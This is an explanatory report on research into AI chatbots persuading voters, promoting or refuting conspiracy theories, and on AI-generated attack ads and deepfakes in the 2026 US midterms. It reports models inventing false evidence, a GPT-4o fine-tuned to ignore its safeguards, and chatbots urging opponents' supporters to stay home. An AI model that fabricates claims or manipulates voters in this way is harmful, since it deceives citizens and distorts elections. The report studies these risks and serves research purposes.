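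Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that, in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the effect of ads that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues suspect that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. If so, chatbots might move voters even more in a race between little-known candidates like Ortiz and Lind.

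The conversations also changed how people said they would vote if the election were that day:

| Election | Candidate | Effect on support for the candidate (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
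| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each figure compares people who talked to the candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's, so it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. Each chatbot had a smaller effect on its own. The pro-Harris chatbot raised people's support for Harris by 2.1 points from before the conversation, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised support for Trump by 1.4.

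The American chatbots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and gave the other side's supporters reasons to stay home, such as the argument that one vote wouldn't change the result. Encouragement raised people's stated chance of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100, but discouragement had no detectable effect. These results don't show whether attacking a candidate keeps that candidate's supporters at home, because the chatbots argued against voting, not against the candidate.

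About 84 percent of the American participants answered a second survey, on average 41 days later, and roughly a third of the effect on preferences remained. That survey ended before Election Day, and the researchers explained the experiment to participants before they voted, so the results can't show how anyone voted.

The American chatbots changed preferences more when they discussed policy than when they discussed personal qualities. Both sets of chatbots had instructions to emphasize their own candidate's strengths, so this result is closer to a comparison of two kinds of praise than to further evidence against personal attacks, which did badly in the British leaflet experiment. The difference was also fairly weak. One referee, in the peer reviews that *Nature* published with the study, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, doubted that it would hold up after a correction for the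 number of tests. Lin and colleagues added a correction and reported that it did not meaningfully change their conclusions. They found no reliable difference between the two topics for vote choice.

### Criticism of the opponent

Each chatbot had instructions to explain why its candidate was better than the other one, but to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". In most conversations, the chatbot therefore probably praised its candidate or gently contrasted the two. In one Canadian example, the chatbot compared Carney to an experienced ship's captain and then said that other candidates might lack that experience.

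Lin and colleagues had two language models score each conversation transcript for 27 persuasion tactics, including attacks, giving each tactic 0, 0.5 or 1. Three tactics closely match attack, positive and contrast messages: "highlight opposition negatives", "highlight own side positives" and "contrast negatives and positives". Others cover name-calling, critical testimonials and attempts to make voters angry.

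The researchers calculated the contrast score from the scores for criticism and praise. If a conversation had full marks for both, they gave it 1 for contrast and 0 for criticism and praise, so that contrast messages would not count as attacks. One of the published rules looks like a misprint. It changes a conversation's scores from 1 for criticism and 0.5 for praise to 0.5 for criticism and 1 for praise. If the analysis used that rule as printed, it would have treated conversations that were mostly attacks as mostly positive.

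According to a referee's summary in the peer review file, politeness, facts and personalized replies were associated with more persuasion in the American conversations, while negativity and anger were not. This is weak evidence that attacks persuade poorly, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which conversations would contain attacks. A chatbot chooses its next argument partly in response to the voter, which can create a misleading correlation.

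Suppose Ortiz's chatbot talks to 200 voters, and criticizing Lind has no effect at all. Half the voters are receptive and move 6 points toward Ortiz whatever the chatbot writes. The other half are resistant and move 1 point. Receptive voters complain about Lind more often, and the chatbot tends to join in:

| Voters | Conversations that criticize Lind | Conversations that don't | Shift toward Ortiz |
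|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive | 70 | 30 | 6 points |
| Resistant | 20 | 80 | 1 point |

The average shift is 4.9 points in conversations that criticize Lind and 2.4 points in the others. A researcher who compared the transcripts would conclude that attacks worked about twice as well, even though they had no effect. If the chatbot instead turned to criticism when voters resisted, attacks would look counterproductive.

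Lin and colleagues left one tactic, answering objections, out of the analysis because its use depends on how many objections a voter raises. Their results for personalization support this caution. Personalization strongly predicted persuasion in the American conversations, but when the researchers randomly assigned some Polish chatbots not to personalize, those chatbots persuaded about as well as the others. Personalization may matter more in American elections, or the American correlation may not be causal.

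None of the randomized conditions compared attack with promotion. The closest was a prompt in the Polish experiment that gave the chatbot no advice on how to persuade, and so dropped the instruction to be positive. The chatbots used much the same tactics as they did with the advice, except that they told fewer stories, and their persuasiveness did not detectably change. So these models apparently didn't attack more when their instructions allowed it, but this doesn't show what would happen if a campaign asked them to attack.

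How the experiments measured preferences is another obstacle. Two of the referees, the communication scholars Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out that a single scale from one candidate to the other doesn't show what people think of each one. Suppose a chatbot moves voters 3 points toward Ortiz. They might like Ortiz more, like Lind less, or like both less, with a bigger drop for Lind. In a two-candidate race, the scale measures the net effect reasonably well, but it can't show backlash or a third candidate's gains.

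### Facts and the number of claims

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots to persuade without facts or evidence. These chatbots changed preferences less in both countries. The difference was clearest for Poilievre, whose support rose by 7.2 points after conversations with the standard chatbot and by 2.5 points with the one told to avoid facts. For Carney and both Polish candidates, avoiding facts did not reliably change the effect on vote choice.

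The ban on facts also forbade rational argument and critical thinking, and one referee called the wording "extremely lobotomizing". The chatbots instead used metaphors about ships, gardens and similar subjects. The experiment therefore shows that reasoned argument worked better than vague metaphor, but not how much of the difference came from the facts alone.

A companion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models in more than 91,000 conversations about 707 political issues. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led the study. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the most persuasive configuration moved opinions by 16 points on average and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Bigger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion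 made more difference, increasing some models' persuasiveness by as much as 50 percent. The models that gave the most information were the most persuasive and also made the most errors.

David Rand, who worked on both studies, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025), he denies that lies are more compelling than the truth, and the election experiments found no link between a conversation's accuracy and its persuasiveness. Errors are riskier for an attacker, though, because each false claim about Lind gives Lind something to disprove.

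If making more claims makes a chatbot more persuasive, it should do best on subjects with plenty of material. As a commissioner, Lind has a long public record of votes, while Ortiz may have none. Ortiz's chatbot could then make many specific criticisms of Lind but only a few specific claims about Ortiz. But Lind's chatbot could use the same record to list Lind's achievements, and the experiments on policy issues can't show whether attacks on Lind or messages promoting Lind would gain more from it.

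Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models with the information-heavy prompt that had worked best in Hackenburg's 2025 study and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, the prompt seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, but it lowered GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. A campaign therefore can't assume that a prompt that makes one model more persuasive will do the same for another.

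### Arguing for a policy and arguing against it

Policies seem to offer a simple way to compare positive and negative persuasion, because a chatbot can argue for or against the same proposal. Lin and colleagues did this with 501 people just before Massachusetts voted in 2024 on whether to legalize and regulate psychedelic substances. One chatbot argued for a yes vote, another argued for a no vote, and a third, the control, argued that cats are better than dogs. The two political chatbots moved opinions by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on people's initial views, far more than chatbots did in the presidential race. The two chatbots' claims were about equally accurate.

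But a chatbot that argues against a ballot measure is also defending the current law, so it isn't necessarily attacking. And because no candidates are involved, there can be no backlash.

The benchmark by Chen and colleagues found a striking difference between the two directions. In November 2025, 6,157 people took part in an experiment on two proposals, a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Chatbots argued for a proposal with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side, compared with a control group:

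| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

On average, the models moved people about twice as far when arguing for a policy (21.2 points) as when arguing against it (10.3 points). A reader might take this as evidence that AI is better at promoting policies than at criticizing them.

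The 10.9-point gap could come from the direction of the argument, the party it favored, the people who heard it, or some mixture. Both proposals are Democratic positions, so every chatbot that argued for them was also moving people toward the Democratic side, and every chatbot that argued against them was moving people toward the Republican side. The listeners differed as well, because opponents of the policies heard arguments for them and supporters heard arguments against. Opponents may have held their views less firmly than supporters did.

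Adding proposals that Republicans favor would help separate these explanations. For each set of proposals, let the gap be the effect of arguing for them minus the effect of arguing against them. With Republican proposals, the party and the listeners switch places while the direction of the argument stays the same. If the party and listener effects are equally strong in both sets, then

effect of direction = (gap for Democratic proposals + gap for Republican proposals) ÷ 2

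The benchmark does not include the gap for Republican proposals, which is needed to work out how much of the 10.9-point gap is due to direction. Direction would explain all of it if the Republican gap were also 10.9 points, and none of it if that gap were −10.9. If the Republican gap were 3 points, direction would account for about 7 of the 10.9 points, and party and listeners for about 4.

The candidate's party or the listeners may explain part of the difference. In the American election experiment, both chatbots promoted their own candidate, but the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters more than the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters. In Canada, however, the estimated effect on vote choice was slightly larger for the Conservative, Poilievre. Chen and colleagues warn that the gap could come from the recruitment of participants or the choice of issues.

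They also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten tactics. More argumentative conversations, in which the chatbot challenged or rebutted the participant, persuaded people less. That fits the idea that confrontation backfires, but the chatbots may also have argued more with people who were never going to change their minds. The rating also measures only how a chatbot treated the participant, and a chatbot can criticize Lind while politely agreeing with the voter.

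### AI against human persuaders

AI's usefulness to campaigns depends on how it compares with the human volunteers, canvassers and ads they already have. In the 2025 experiment described at the start of the report, an older Claude model and campaign ads persuaded people about equally well. In the newer benchmark, conversations with four 2025 models raised support for the tuition proposal by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

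Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave AI a harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants gave their opinion on one of ten British policy questions before and after exchanging text messages with a person or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, chose the policy positions themselves and did about eight hours of paid research on them.

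| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see how well their earlier conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. After about eight hours with the tool, the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

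The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

The most likely reason is the number of claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants were also bad at noticing errors, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

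A thirty-second ad has no room for 37 claims, so a campaign that uses AI to write ads shouldn't expect the same advantage as in conversations. The experiment may understate what human campaigners can do, because participants couldn't paste in prepared text. Lind's volunteers, for example, could save a good explanation of the hospital vote and send it within seconds.

When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human experts' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A single conversation in the spring would therefore have little effect by November. The experiment involved policies, so AI's advantage over human experts may be different when the goal is to change votes for a candidate.

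Still, it shows why a lead in technology is easy to mistake for an attack advantage. Suppose a human persuader moves a voter 8 points toward their own side and an AI moves the voter 13 points, whether they are attacking or defending. Suppose also that opposing messages simply cancel each other out. Ortiz attacks and Lind defends:

| | Lind's side uses people | Lind's side uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ortiz's side uses people | 0 | −5 |
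| Ortiz's side uses AI | +5 | 0 |

The numbers are Ortiz's gain in points. Attacking and defending work equally well in this example, and Ortiz's gain disappears once Lind has the same AI. But if attackers adopted AI before defenders did, researchers studying real races would find attackers gaining 5 points and might wrongly conclude that AI favors attack.

### When both sides have AI

The example assumes that opposing messages cancel out, but the experiments can't confirm this because every conversation had one persuader and no opponent. Even in an experiment that assigns half its participants to a pro-Harris chatbot and half to a pro-Trump chatbot, each participant hears only one side.

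Suppose two experiments find that Ortiz's chatbot moves voters 10 points toward Ortiz and Lind's chatbot moves them 10 points toward Lind. A voter who talks to both might end up where they started. But if Lind's chatbot goes second and can answer Ortiz's charges one by one, the voter might finish 4 points closer to Lind. If the charges make a lasting first impression, the voter might finish 4 points closer to Ortiz. All three outcomes are consistent with the two experiments, because each tested only one side's chatbot.

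AI's effect may shrink when it faces an opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to think of counterarguments. An opposing chatbot would supply those counterarguments, and it could check far more claims than a human volunteer could. This might help the defender most when an attack contains many errors. But a voter who has just read 37 claims may not have the patience to read 37 replies, which would give the advantage to whichever side reached the voter first.

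Voters would also choose which chatbot to talk to, if any. In the election experiments, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate changed their preferences most, but they are also the least likely to start talking to it. Vargiu and Nai note that voters in real campaigns encounter many competing messages and can ignore any source. Ortiz's chatbot might therefore talk mostly to people who already dislike Lind.

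The target of an AI attack can also criticize the AI instead of answering the charges. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the effect of its correction by 28 percent. Most of the effect remained, so Lind couldn't rely on such a warning alone. The warning might also make voters distrust any chatbot that a candidate uses for defense.

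Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both campaigns use the same few models, the companies that build them could influence the contest by deciding what the models will argue. A model that praised candidates but refused to criticize them would favor positive messages, even if attacks were just as persuasive. In the benchmark's second experiment, the models almost always argued the side they were given, and the researchers report only one conversation in which Claude presented both sides instead. But those arguments were about wages and tuition, and a model that will argue against a minimum wage may be more likely to refuse to attack Lind.

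## AI used to spread false claims and to refute them

The best-known early experiments on AI and false beliefs used AI defensively, to correct those beliefs. Psychologists had long treated conspiracy theories as the standard example of beliefs that evidence can't change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory and hold it for different reasons, so a standard fact sheet leaves many of those reasons unanswered.

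Participants described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The model argued against the theory and answered their evidence with some participants, and discussed something unrelated with the rest. The refutation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chat in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another. Follow-up surveys in the first experiment showed no detectable decline in the effect after two months. By comparison, only about a third of the chatbots' effect on candidate preferences in the American election experiment remained after 41 days.

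The exact figures may change slightly, because *Science* attached a warning to the article in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the analysis applied the screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put extra rows in the public dataset. The corrected files, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, cover 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still show a fall in belief of about 20 percent. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

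In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested why the conversations work by removing one feature at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The effect persisted when they halved the length of the AI's replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It fell substantially only when they told the AI not to use facts or arguments. Lind therefore may not need to draw voters into a long chat, but tailoring a message requires knowing why a particular voter believes the charge.

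A campaign also has to answer charges that are only days old, when there may be little evidence to cite. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking with an AI reduced such beliefs soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI lowered belief in participants' theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with a static list of known facts. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions. Lind has the donation form on file and could refute that charge on the first day, but a charge that takes an investigation to disprove would be harder to answer, with or without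 AI.

### One model arguing both sides

These experiments showed that AI can help a defender, but not whether it would help an attacker just as much. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared the two directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, first released as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

The four experiments involved 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, so beliefs had room to move in either direction. They then randomly assigned each person to an AI that promoted the theory or one that refuted it. The same kinds of people therefore heard both sides, which avoids the problem with the minimum-wage benchmark, where supporters and opponents of a policy heard different sides.

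The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained to ignore its safeguards, and the second used the standard version. The third added an instruction to be truthful, and the fourth used leading models from several companies. Except in the third experiment, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100:

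| Model | After promotion | After refutation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, promotion and refutation worked about equally well. In the first experiment, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 point in favor of refutation to 4 points in favor of promotion, so a large advantage for either is unlikely. But refutation moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for promotion.

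Participants also liked the AI that promoted false claims better than the one that refuted them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger, more informative and less adversarial, and their trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after refutation. The AI was the experiment's closest equivalent to a sponsor, and it faced no backlash for misleading people, but participants had not yet been told that it might have lied.

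### When a correction follows

Everyone who had heard the AI promote a theory was then told that it might have used false information. A second AI, given the whole earlier conversation, rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. With standard GPT-4o, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

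The defender therefore won the exchange, but under ideal conditions. The correction came within minutes, reached everyone and had a complete record of the attack. In a campaign, as in the earlier hospital example, the result depends on the share *f* of the attack's audience that the reply reaches. The first experiment's figures give

average change in belief = 13.6 − 19.2 × *f*

The reply has to reach about 71 percent of the audience to bring average belief back to where it started, or about 77 percent using the figures for standard GPT-4o.

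Participants also never heard the theory promoted again after the correction, whereas Ortiz could answer Lind's reply with a new charge.

### What people would share

The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to share it. After refutation, the share who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion had much less effect. Claude and Grok each raised the share who would probably post in support by less than 9 points, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance.

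Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing claims that might be false because it can hurt their reputation. If that applies to campaigns, a false charge against Lind could persuade many voters in private without spreading much. But someone who would be embarrassed to post that the moon landing was faked may still post that Lind is corrupt, especially among friends who already dislike Lind.

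### An instruction to be truthful

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This reduced the effect of promotion from 11.9 points to 4.6 but made no detectable difference to the effect of refutation. An automated fact-check found that the share of false claims in promotion conversations fell from 22.8 percent to 5.9 percent.

Part of the drop came from the 14.8 percent of promotion conversations in which the AI did not argue for the theory as instructed. In many of them, it began to present accurate information and argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points across this 14.8 percent, so it must have risen by about 8 points in the rest for the overall average to be 4.6. By this estimate, slightly more than half of the lost effect came from the AI failing to promote the theory, and the rest came from weaker arguments.

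An AI that makes only true statements can still mislead by leaving out context or by combining facts in a way that suggests something false. Ortiz's chatbot could tell voters that Lind took money from a hospital chain and later voted to close a county hospital. A fact-checker who examined each statement separately would find both true, even if Lind had returned the money years before the vote.

The instruction would also do little against attacks that are true and fair. It weakened promotion of the theories because about 91 percent of them were false, so the facts usually supported the refuter. But Lind did vote to close the hospital, and a truthful AI could still use that vote to full effect in an attack.

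Companies can build in a similar restriction, but most of the models tested did not have an effective one. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97 percent of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to in only 21 percent. It usually argued against the theory, and people assigned to hear the theory promoted ended up believing it 14 points less. Between 41 percent (Claude) and 89 percent (Gemini) of the claims the other models made in support of the theories were false. A campaign that wanted to lie could therefore have switched to another model, or used one with its safeguards removed.

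### How far this applies to candidates

The design comes close to testing offense against defense, because the same model argued both sides to similar people about similar claims. The results can't be due to the attacker being a better writer than the defender, as they could be if humans had written the arguments.

A race between candidates differs from these experiments in ways that could help either side. The conspiracy theory had no sponsor for voters to punish and no rival who would gain if they believed it. The experiments also measured belief, not feelings about candidates, so they would miss a belief echo, in which Lind stays less popular even after a correction convinces voters that the claim is false. They would also miss any anger at Ortiz that the correction caused, which could help Lind more than the belief figures suggest.

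The experiments also had no equivalent of Ortiz's positive ad about reopening the hospital, so they can't show whether a campaign would gain more by spreading a false charge or by promoting its own candidate.

### Dialogues about election denial

Claims that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election are closer to a campaign attack, since party leaders spread them and many voters have a stake in them. Before the 2024 election, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues tested AI refutations on Republicans who endorsed such claims (*Dialogues on Democracy*). One version of the AI answered each person's evidence with facts, and another also tailored its arguments to the person's values. In one comparison group, the AI said the claim was false without giving facts. In another, people talked to it about cats and dogs.

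The fact-based conversation reduced people's belief that fraud had changed the result. The reduction was 3.7 points larger than with the bare statement in the first experiment, and 3.6 points larger than with the chat about pets in the second. People's confidence in their own fraud claims fell by 4.1 and 4.4 points. Appealing to people's values worked no better than using facts alone. The conversations did not reliably change whether people expected a fair count in 2024, how they felt about the two parties or, in the second experiment, how likely they were to vote.

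The abstract of *Dialogues on Democracy* reports that the strongest deniers changed their minds most, but the supplementary tests give this little support. Most showed no reliable link between people's initial belief and the size of the effect, and in one, the fact-based conversation worked slightly less well on strong deniers.

These effects are about a third of the 10.6 points the 2024 study found among people who chose election fraud as their conspiracy theory. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a University of Maryland study, had even less encouraging results, with most participants' views indistinguishable before and after.

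A longer treatment can do more. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) recruited 871 conservative Republicans just before the 2024 vote and randomly assigned them to lessons on either election integrity or the branches of government. The election training, which had about 24 modules, raised belief in the integrity of the 2020 election by 10.9 points, and the gains persisted two weeks later. Both groups had incentives to learn the facts and an AI tutor to explain them, so the tutor alone doesn't account for the gain. Evidence can therefore reduce election denial, but few voters would complete 24 modules to check a single claim, such as whether Lind hid a donation.

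### Replies adapted to their context

Lind's supporters could also use AI to answer hostile comments online. Researchers call a reply counterspeech when it challenges a hateful or toxic message without removing it. Most AI systems that write counterspeech receive only the message they are answering. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (July 2026), Cima, Miaschi and colleagues tested whether more information would improve the replies.

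They created 36 versions of a system based on Llama 2, an older open model, to answer toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Some versions had learned the style of those communities. Others received the two preceding messages in the thread, ten of the user's earlier posts, or a summary of the user's interests and writing style. People recruited online then judged the replies. Simple prompts that combined the conversation with the user's history made replies seem more suitable and persuasive, but several other ways of adding context made them seem worse.

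The experiment measured how persuasive outside raters found the replies, not whether anyone changed their mind or behavior. This matters because Cima and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which AI replies tailored to hateful posts increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. Toxic comments also differ from most campaign attacks. A calm reply to an insult might impress other readers even if it annoys the person who wrote the insult, and in an election those readers may matter more than that person.

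### Attacks on the defender's credibility

An attacker can also try to discredit the AI that delivers the correction. The 28 percent loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, mentioned earlier, came from the strongest of three warnings they tested. Their participants held at least one of six economic views that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, each person randomly saw one of four screens:

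| Screen before the conversation | Result |
|---|---|
| No information | Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale |
| General warning that AI can be biased | No detectable difference from no information |
| Warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party | Agreement fell by 0.93 points, 23 percent less |
| The same warning, plus facts about OpenAI's chief executive and a photo with a politician from the other party | Agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less |

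The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception, from 34 percent to 22 percent. It worked on supporters of both parties. People who saw it wrote and argued more, apparently because they now saw the conversation as a partisan fight. They did not dismiss the AI or lose interest.

*Just the Facts* seems to suggest the opposite. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, or describing the conversation as a debate, did not detectably weaken the refutation. Voters may accept an AI that openly argues with them but resist one that seems to work for the other party. The experiment could also have missed a modest loss, such as 28 percent, because Costello and colleagues made its groups only large enough to detect a halving of the effect.

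DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only an AI that corrected misconceptions, so it remains unknown whether the same warning would weaken an AI attacker. Their explanation suggests that it would, since people were reacting to the source's supposed loyalties and not to the quality of its facts. To see why this matters, suppose an AI attack raises belief in a false charge by 12 points and an AI correction lowers it by 15, roughly as in the experiment with standard GPT-4o. A successful warning cuts either effect by 28 percent:

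| Whose AI the warning weakens | Attack | Correction | Change in belief left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +12.0 | −15.0 | −3.0 |
| Defender's only | +12.0 | −10.8 | +1.2 |
| Attacker's only | +8.6 | −15.0 | −6.4 |
| Both | +8.6 | −10.8 | −2.2 |

Weakening both AIs equally helps the attacker a little in this example, because the correction had the larger effect to begin with. But the false charge outweighs the correction only if warnings weaken the defender's AI more, which could easily happen. Voters who open a chatbot on Ortiz's website already know whose side it is on, so a warning tells them little. A warning can do more damage to a correction from a supposedly neutral assistant, because voters trusted it more. It could do the same damage to an attacker's AI that hides its sponsor, but Lind would first have to find out who was behind it.

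The defender can get around the warning by having someone else present the refutation. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-written refutations still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought a human expert had written them. Lind could use AI to find the evidence and have a volunteer or a local newspaper present it, and Ortiz could do the same with an attack.

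## AI-generated attack ads in the 2026 US midterms

Campaigns spent only about $50,000 on AI-made ads in the 2024 US elections. By mid-October 2026, spending on such ads for the midterms had passed $137 million, according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. Some of the best-known ads showed opponents doing or saying things that never happened. The ads provide good evidence of how campaigns attack with AI and how targets reply, but much less evidence of whether the attacks win votes.

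### Attacks and replies

James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for US Senate in Texas, was a frequent target. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad in which a fake Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, published the ad, which drew millions of views. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes a National Republican Senatorial Committee ad in which a lifelike Talarico reads his old tweets aloud and adds comments such as "this one is touching". In the Bible ad from Ken Paxton's campaign, the fake Talarico draws himself in crayon on the page while repeating the real candidate's remarks on gender and religion out of context.

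The last two ads mix Talarico's real tweets with invented comments on them. Viewers who see an "AI generated" label learn that the footage is fake, but not which of the words are. Even a voter who knows what was faked may dislike Talarico for the tweets, so he would have to explain what he meant by them as well as expose the fake.

Talarico's replies mostly criticized the method. On Instagram he said Republicans had no real attacks and were making up fake ones. In a later ad, he walks through a warehouse of televisions playing the attacks, denies several of the charges, and says "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another ad comments on the AI ads with the disclaimer "Made by humans, not AI", but also attacks Paxton, accusing him of selling off Texas for data centers. In the experiment on exchanges described earlier, targets did better with a positive reply than with a counterattack,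 but nobody has published a comparable test of Talarico's ads.

In his Republican primary, Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie faced AI-generated ads that showed him in a fictional "throuple" with the progressive Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar (The Donut, 2026). Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes one pro-Massie AI ad that showed his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Donald Trump in a foxhole. Both sides used invented scenes to accuse the opposing candidate of disloyalty. Massie lost, but because both sides attacked with AI, his defeat doesn't show that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

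Some AI-generated attack ads make no checkable claim. In April a Republican group released an ad about Sherrod Brown, a former Democratic senator from Ohio who was running to return to Washington. It shows a fake Brown lingering at the end of a birthday party, stabbing at leftover cake, while the hosts complain that he won't leave. Brown's spokesperson called it a false advertisement with fake images. Fact-checkers can confirm that the party never happened, but they can't refute the ad's point that Brown's time is over, because that is an opinion.

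A target can also go to the authorities. Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor of Texas, filed a police report after her opponent, Dan Patrick, posted a fake video of her at a football game, cheering for new taxes. Texas bans deceptive deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) meant to influence an election, but only within 30 days of the vote. Patrick's campaign called its videos parodies and said it had published none of them within those 30 days. The videos seem to have disappeared from Patrick's account, but only after voters had seen them.

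### What the count covers

The Wesleyan Media Project has tracked AI-made ads through the campaign. It published its first count on May 28 (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) and updated it on September 4 (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). The number of ads in October comes from *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), and the disclaimer rate comes from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cites the fact-checking organization Poynter for the figures after the election.

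| Count | Ads | Spending | From Republican or allied sponsors | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 52% of ads |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% of ads, 78% of spending |
| October 11 | 220 | $137 million | 88% of spending | More than 70% of ads |
| After the election | – | $187 million | 90% of ads | – |

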